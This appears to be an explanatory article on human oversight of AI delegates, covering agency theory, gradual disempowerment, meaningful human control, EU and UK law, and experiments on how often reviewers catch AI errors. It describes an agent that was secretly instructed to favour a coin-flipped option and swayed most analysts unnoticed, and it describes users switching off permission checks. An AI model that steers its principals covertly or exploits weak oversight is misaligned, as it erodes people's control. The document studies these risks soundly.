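# Human oversight and AI delegates: keeping people in control when AI acts for them

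## What are AI delegates, and why does human oversight of them matter?

An AI delegate is an artificial intelligence system that acts for an identified person or group, called its principal, and may make some choices without asking first. Delegates can book travel, answer suppliers, bid in markets and, in some proposals, vote. Human oversight covers the ways people watch these systems, check their work, step in and overrule them. The topic draws on law, economics and political theory because people delegated decisions to employees, lawyers and members of parliament long before they could delegate them to software.

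*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies two of those older bodies of thought to AI. The common law treats agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Economists study what goes wrong in such relationships: the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, has discretion, and may want something different. Kolt thinks both apply now because the technology has moved from language models that produce text on request to agents that plan and act. An AI delegate can send a letter itself, while a chatbot that drafts one leaves the sending to its user. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 as its first agent, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

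For example, a tenant in a block of forty flats might have an AI delegate negotiate her lease renewal with the landlord's managing agent, which uses an AI system of its own. She has told the delegate that she wants to stay, can pay at most £1,250 a month and would like a two-year term. In the same month, the residents vote on insulating the building, which would raise every household's monthly charge now and cut heating bills later. She has no time for the meeting, so the delegate speaks and votes for her. She remains the principal throughout, and she will owe the rent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use online accounts for their owners, likewise includes in its definition that the agent represents the account holder and never takes their place.

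### Instructed delegates and trustees

Suppose the tenant dislikes the higher charge and would vote no. An instructed delegate does what its principal says or would say, so it votes no. A trustee acts in what it judges to be the principal's interest, so it might vote yes if it judges that she will save more on heating than she pays for the work. Political theorists have argued over this choice for centuries. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

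*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles. Four models, all since superseded, voted on a set of policies on behalf of one hundred fictional American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how each outcome would affect the voter in the short and long term, and the vote went to the option with the higher weighted total. When the weighting favored the long term, support for limiting carbon emissions, which most experts favor, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Support for more immigration, on which experts have no consensus, rose from 59% to 92%, moving toward the position the models took when they had no voter to represent.

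So a trustee may bring in its maker's leanings as well as expert knowledge. The experiment cannot show that the trustee votes served anyone, because the voters were fictional and had no interests to check the votes against.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the three usual positions a person can have relative to the loop, each with its own weakness. Here is how they apply to the lease.

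| Position | What the tenant does | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each offer before the delegate sends it | Too many offers arrive and she starts clicking yes |
| On the loop | Follows the negotiation and can stop it | Her attention wanders |
| Over the loop | Sets the rent limit and later reviews the overall result | She finds a bad clause after it binds her |

The top two rows differ in whether the process can produce anything without the person. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person in the loop, who is a necessary part of the process, and a person on the loop, who can correct it from outside while it runs by default. If the tenant falls ill for a week, she gets no lease if she is in the loop, but if she is on the loop she may end up with a lease she has never read.

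The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person gives feedback for training. Users of AI agents now do all of these, often by answering a pop-up. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task, and they recommend mixing the positions according to the stakes. For example, the tenant could let the delegate exchange messages freely but decide on the final terms herself.

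Many people seem to want AI to do most of the work on a task but leave consequential decisions or final approval to them. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents wanted this across the tasks other than scheduling appointments. For scheduling, 76.8% of answers asked the AI to carry out the task on its own.

### Formal and real authority

The tenant has final approval of the lease but may not control what it contains. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the terms for this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. In the paper's example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control.

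Their model has a principal and an agent facing several possible projects that look alike at first. With some effort the principal learns what each project is worth, and she succeeds with probability $E$. The agent succeeds with probability $e$. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its own favourite and she accepts, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. That project is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

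$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The agent has real authority whenever it is informed and she is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)\,e$.

Control can shift quickly to the delegate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tenant studies the options properly one time in ten and the delegate understands them 95% of the time. The delegate's choice then prevails in about 86% of cases (0.9 × 0.95), although she could veto any of them. Before counting her effort, she gets about 87% of the best possible result if their interests match well ($\alpha$ = 0.9), but about 53% if they match poorly ($\alpha$ = 0.5).

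The same formula explains why she checks so little. The benefit of a small increase in $E$ is $(1-\alpha e)B$ per unit, which shrinks as the delegate becomes better informed and better matched to her. When that benefit is small, approving without reading is a reasonable use of a busy person's time, and appeals to be more careful will not increase it. But the model assumes that $\alpha$ is known, and a tenant with a new delegate can hardly learn how well it matches her interests except by checking.

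Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps every formal right. These include overload and urgent decisions, both of which are common with AI delegates. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can also acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. If the landlord's side offers seven packages and the delegate shows the tenant three, the delegate has already done most of the choosing by ruling out the other four.

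In the 1997 model, losing control had an offsetting benefit, because a subordinate who does not expect to be overruled works harder to find good projects. People who work alongside AI still need that encouragement, even if the software has no obvious need of it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analysed an organisation that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI system whose choices are closer to what the organisation wants. When the organisation needs the employee to keep learning, it is more likely to leave the decision with the employee and may even invest less in making the AI reliable, so keeping people competent to decide can make today's decisions less accurate.

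### How much people already hand over

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most research on this question asks people what they intend to do or remember doing. Records of actual use are better evidence, but AI companies hold nearly all of them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let three outside groups study its records through a tool that reports only totals and summaries (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Only one group, at Stanford, measured what people delegate. Researchers at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied time saved in programming.

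*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results, which are based on 249,834 conversations. An AI classifier rated each task by whether an error could be undone, who outside the conversation would see the result, and how much damage a mistake would do. In 34% of conversations, there was no task to rate. Of the rest, 44% were consequential, meaning they affected outsiders or were hard to reverse, and another 12% were high-stakes. These two groups make up 56% of the conversations with a task, or about 37% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance, which includes the tenant's lease, had the highest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%.

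Users led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Claude worked alone or with minimal input in 18.2% of conversations, but that share rose to 58.7% for slide presentations and fell to 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

Users substantially reworked Claude's output in 46% of the most trivial tasks and 60% of consequential ones, but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where more users asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. But a person who asks what a clause means before signing is also exercising oversight, and the share of users who took the output unchanged was lowest in high-stakes tasks, at 13%. We can't tell from these totals which interpretation is right.

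The larger limitation is that the Stanford sample came from the ordinary chat service and left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the Anthropic products that act on a user's behalf. A chatbot does nothing between its user's messages, so a high share of human-led conversations is to be expected. The study is good evidence that people bring serious matters to AI, but weak evidence about how much control they keep once the AI can act. Claude's judgements also produced the categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors in them are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

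### From one lease to whole institutions

An AI-mediated institution is a firm, market, agency, court or political body in which AI systems do much of the deciding, drafting or negotiating. The tenant's building becomes a small AI-mediated institution when the landlord's system sets the rents and most households send AI delegates to the vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if enough institutions become AI-mediated, people could permanently lose their influence over society. Their scenario doesn't require AI to rebel or its capabilities to jump suddenly.

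Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Institutions have also needed people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on this less visible reason. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and wages take about 60% of national income, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators depend on guards who could refuse an order. By contrast, states that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them.

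AI could let governments stop relying on their citizens. If AI does most of the work, it also generates most of the tax revenue, and it can staff much of the police and the army. Competition also gives firms a reason to reduce human oversight, because close human review puts them at a disadvantage against rivals that don't insist on it.

Once institutions can operate without people, people's deliberate means of controlling them also weaken. A strike achieves little if the firm no longer needs the workers, and people without wages have little spending power. Elections may continue, but politicians may rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. Where institutions already reward harmful conduct, such as selling an addictive product, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

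We also cannot rely on one institution to rescue another. If the state taxes AI profits and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to secure food and shelter.

Even if every AI system follows its own instructions, their combined effect can drift away from what people want, and making any single delegate more obedient would not prevent this. In the tenant's building, every delegate might get its household the best lease on offer, and the landlord's system might fill the flats at the best rent, as its owner asked. After some years, the leases could have grown into documents that only software reads, with no residents attending the residents' meeting.

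The historical half of the argument has real support, although oil states test it only in part because they still need human police and soldiers. The second half is extrapolation, and Kulveit and colleagues note that nobody has yet seen institutions without this dependence on people. Pensioners are evidence against it, since democracies no longer need their labour, yet they keep their votes and often a good deal of political weight. Formal rights can therefore outlast economic usefulness for a large minority. But pensioners have the support of working people who expect to grow old themselves, and that support would be missing if almost nobody worked.

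Among the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, three bear directly on delegates:

- Regulation should mandate human oversight for critical decisions.
- AI systems or their outputs should meet high standards of human understandability, so that people can still find their own way through law, institutional processes and science.
- Developers should build AI delegates that advocate for people's interests with high fidelity and can keep up with the competition that is displacing people.

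These are research directions without designs, each described in a sentence or less in the original. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because every limit gives up some economic value, which gives firms and countries a reason to evade it.

The proposals also conflict with each other. A delegate fast enough to compete with the landlord's system will make moves that the tenant cannot review one by one. A law requiring her signature would protect her formal authority, but it would not increase her real authority unless she also had the time and knowledge to judge what she signs. Experiments also give reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors even when they try. Kulveit and colleagues do not say what a high-fidelity delegate should be faithful to. A delegate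 faithful to the tenant's words votes against the insulation, while one faithful to her interests may vote for it. It is also disputed whether people would stay in control of institutions even if everyone had a perfectly faithful delegate.

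## What makes human control meaningful, and what does the law require?

A person can have formal authority over a decision and contribute nothing to it, as when a tenant approves a lease she hasn't read. The usual name for what she lacks is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and several governments wanted people to stay in control of lethal decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts how researchers came to agree that the seemingly obvious solution, keeping a person in or on the loop, guarantees little when a system works far faster and on a far larger scale than anyone can supervise.

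Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to screen claims for disability support. A man misses his medical assessment because he is in hospital, and the system recommends refusing his claim. The office's rules excuse absences for a good reason, and his file contains a letter from the hospital. A caseworker has to sign off the refusal. She has two minutes and her screen shows the recommendation without the file, so she signs without seeing the letter.

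### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet. The paper starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. It treats all the people and machines that produce a decision as one such process. In the benefits office, that process includes the software, the caseworker, her screen and the time limit.

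The tracking condition requires this whole process to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. For the missed assessment, it has two parts:

- If the claimant had no good reason for his absence, the office would refuse the claim.
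- If he had a good reason, the office would not refuse it on that ground.

The office passes the first part and fails the second, because the letter makes no difference to the outcome. A good record so far would not change this. In one of the paper's examples, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and made no mistakes, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The office could likewise refuse the right people for months if few claimants happened to be in hospital.

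Tracking doesn't require a perfect machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a road authority could give driverless cars their own lanes, so that cars that handle cyclists badly never meet them. The office could similarly send every missed assessment to someone who has the file.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The caseworker can't meet this condition because she doesn't know how the system treats hospital stays, but her manager might. If the manager knew that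 the system ignored hospital letters and set the two-minute limit anyway, responsibility for the refusal traces back to the manager.

It is also possible that nobody meets the tracing requirement. The developers may know about the flaw but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors, while the manager accepts responsibility but wrongly believes that the system reads the letters. Each meets only half of the requirement, and the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is properly answerable.

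Both conditions can hold in an office that treats people badly. If its leaders wanted to refuse as many claims as possible, a system that did so would track their reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track, so their definition cannot settle a political dispute about what the benefits system is for. A legislator and an office manager could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether the benefits system meets it.

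### Conditions for the person who signs

A good system with a well-informed manager could satisfy tracking and tracing without any caseworker. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system. They see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

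| Condition | What it requires | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can do something that would really prevent the harm | Probably met: she can return the case |
| Epistemic access (access to information) | She knows enough to see the risk and what to do about it | Fails: the letter is in a file she cannot open |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Met, unless a day of sign-offs has exhausted her |
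| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Probably met, unless her targets reward speed |

She lacks access to information, and extra time alone would not fix that. Even with ten minutes, she would learn nothing more about the hospital without the file. If she had the file and it were thin, she might find the letter in two minutes.

The time limit can also take away her causal power. If returning a case requires a justification that takes five minutes to write, she can't return it in two minutes. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that are real but unattractive from "pseudo-options" that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. The return button is a pseudo-option if the case goes through automatically when her time runs out. Having to justify a decision can make a reviewer more attentive, but if only overrides require a report, she may stop overriding.

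Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, access to information and self-control. So on their account the caseworker is not morally responsible for the wrong refusal, even though she signed it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Such feelings don't determine who is responsible, but they matter in practice because a caseworker who believes that her signature changes nothing has little reason to ask for the file.

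Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because some settings require more knowledge than others. Their list is therefore useful for finding what is missing, but it is little help in deciding how much is enough.

### Oversight as the work of an organisation

In 2025 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework, which breaks the broad conditions into steps that an organisation can check. To monitor a system, overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can take in the time available. The benefits office fails at the first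 step because the caseworker's screen doesn't show the file, so training her to spot errors would achieve little until she could see it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, the caseworker deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers the system's performance over weeks or months. An analyst might notice, for instance, that appeals overturn most refusals for missed assessments, which no caseworker could see from one claim. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, so a compliance officer could insist that the developers retrain the system. The analyst's work protects later claimants, but it helps the man in hospital only if the office reopens his case.

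Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is stricter than the four conditions, since a well-informed and well-meaning caseworker may still miss errors. The researchers tested their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave problems to the other. These were planning exercises, so they do not yet show that organisations using the template do less harm.

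### Humanwashing

On all these accounts, oversight takes substantial effort. An office that wants only the appearance of it can just add a signature. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely controlled robot has a loop, because information flows from the sensors to a person and commands flow back to the machine. In a benefits system, the decision goes out to the claimant and doesn't normally return. A claimant who is told that a caseworker was "in the loop" therefore learns nothing about what the caseworker saw or could change.

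The law can reward companies for merely saying that a human is involved. The European Union's proposed directive on AI liability, withdrawn in 2025, excluded systems in which a human played a role. According to Wilson and colleagues, this gave companies a reason to say that a system had a human in the loop without giving details. Nominal reviewers also attract blame, and Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

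Wilson and colleagues have shown that organisations have an incentive to humanwash. They haven't counted how many do, and they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often reviewers override their systems.

### When a person's involvement counts in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, creates a similar incentive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

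The word "solely" is the weak point in Article 22. If the caseworker's signature counts as human involvement, the article doesn't cover the office's decisions, and the claimants lose its protections.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving SCHUFA's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could tell the applicant that it had decided nothing, and the lender could be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

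By the same reasoning, the recommendation in the benefits office could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is less certain whether the ruling applies to an agency that uses its own system and staff.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

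A caseworker's two-minute sign-off without the file would be unlikely to pass the test, but that doesn't usually make the decision unlawful. The Act allows many significant automated decisions if the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as the health data in a disability claim. Even so, a right to human intervention gives people little protection if the second caseworker also has only two minutes and no file.

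### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and argued that requiring a human reviewer can do harm even if everyone follows the rule sincerely. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithmic decisions. Green thinks that nobody had properly tested whether they can, and that the evidence suggests they can't. Yet the promise of a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one that it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer. Green concludes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

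The argument depends on what agencies would do without these rules. If the benefits office would have had to justify the algorithm on its own merits, and could not have, the rule did harm by allowing the system to be used. If the office would have run the same system with no reviewer, even a weak rule may have stopped a few wrong refusals. Green's claim is most convincing where an agency cites human oversight as its reason for thinking a system safe.

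One reply is that the rules can require evidence that oversight works. Green also wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do it. The benefits office could mix claims with known errors into the ordinary caseload and measure how many wrong refusals its caseworkers stop, at their normal pace and with their normal screens. If they stopped too few, the office could not present their signatures as a safeguard. Such a test is feasible because researchers already measure how often people catch errors in experiments.

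Sterz and colleagues also think it is too early to dismiss oversight, since operators have caught a system's mistakes in documented cases. Gaube and colleagues are more cautious about the testing, because legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements and standard methods may not capture how a whole organisation behaves. Someone would also have to choose the pass mark. Still, requiring evidence would put the burden of proof on the agency, which has the records and the staff. At present, a claimant who suspects that nobody read the file has to show it.

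### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The opening paragraph of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the benefits office.

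Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
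- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate, though a false match in these areas can be very serious for the person concerned. The hiring exercise suggests why the checks should be separate, since two people who rely on each other may check less than one who works alone.

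Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) to access to information, and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the list. Sterz and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 covers the system's output but not its input, which is what the caseworker is missing. She may understand what a recommendation to refuse means, know that the system makes mistakes and have a working override button, but still not learn about the hospital letter.

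The office could still be in breach. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court might decide that support includes the file and enough time to read it. But Article 14 only partly answers Green. It requires effective oversight without specifying what would prove it, and it sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Sterz and colleagues expected technical standards to fill in some of the detail and courts to settle the rest.

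### The new dates

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The wording of Article 14 did not change. The main reasons given in the regulation for the delay are that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

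A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that installs its system in 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

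The same regulation softened a duty that affects reviewers' training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Critics of the delay include people who think the Act requires too much as well as people who want stronger oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. That time would be useful if the standards, once published, explain how to test whether oversight works. Meanwhile, someone in the EU who receives a refusal that a human signed off in two minutes has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, the SCHUFA ruling and any rights of appeal under national law.

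## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that she stops. Ordinary records rarely show it, because a mistake she misses usually looks like any other approved case. Researchers therefore plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers stop. In some tasks people miss nearly all the mistakes, while in others they correct most of an AI system's errors.

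### A dangerous command among safe ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two modes.

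Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

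Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stops alone and 76 points more than the testers stop alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands it missed were hard for people to recognise too.

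Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the fall. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to programmers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, a week before making auto mode the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read the prompt than someone who could lose their own database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Even if the true human rate were three times as high, it would still be less than half the classifier's.

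A more serious gap is that the comparison counts only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of them and be useless, and Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for the experiment. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, so it evidently lets most work through, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

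Records of real use agree with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did or the risks they took. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

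### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve prompts without thinking. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most commands are safe. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to push back on some things. A plan describes what Claude will do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little without the surrounding work. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Because users can reject a sound plan when they prefer another, the 39% measures engagement rather than the share of mistakes they catch.

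Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of approving actions. By June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In those sessions, the user is still formally in charge but isn't prompted to approve or reject actions.

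Public agencies have had a similar experience with older and simpler systems. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to a short set of questions. The group determined what help a person could get. Clerks could move people to a different group, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Like the 97%, this figure would be harmless if the software were nearly always right, but it is hard to believe that so crude a method put more than 99% of people in the right group.

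Officials sometimes notice a system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, which a caseworker who has a recommendation but no file cannot do.

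### Following a coin flip

A dangerous command is clearly a mistake, but much professional work consists of choices on which competent people disagree, and a reviewer can defer to an AI system on these without making a mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of such choices. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was on its fellowship programme.

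They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment has changed, to analyse data with Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it. Each analyst had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
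- compare the farms' results after adjusting for differences between them, or compare how much each group changed over time;
- assess the programme for all members, or only for the farms enrolled in it;
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count each farm equally.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, both options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone and change its view if the evidence clearly went against it.

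Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 86% measures deference, not error. An analyst who finds both options acceptable loses nothing by taking the one on the screen. Many seem to have been in that position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, found that in 39% of the decisions analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But indifference can't explain all of the deference. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

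The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a course when the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. With 50 people, the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Its preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so the result still needs to be tested in another trial.

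In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over the method but limited real authority, because a coin toss largely determined the choice. Ordinary agents don't follow a coin toss, but they do have preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations use the same model, their analysts could reach the same conclusion for the same undisclosed reason, and anyone comparing their reports would mistake this for independent agreement.

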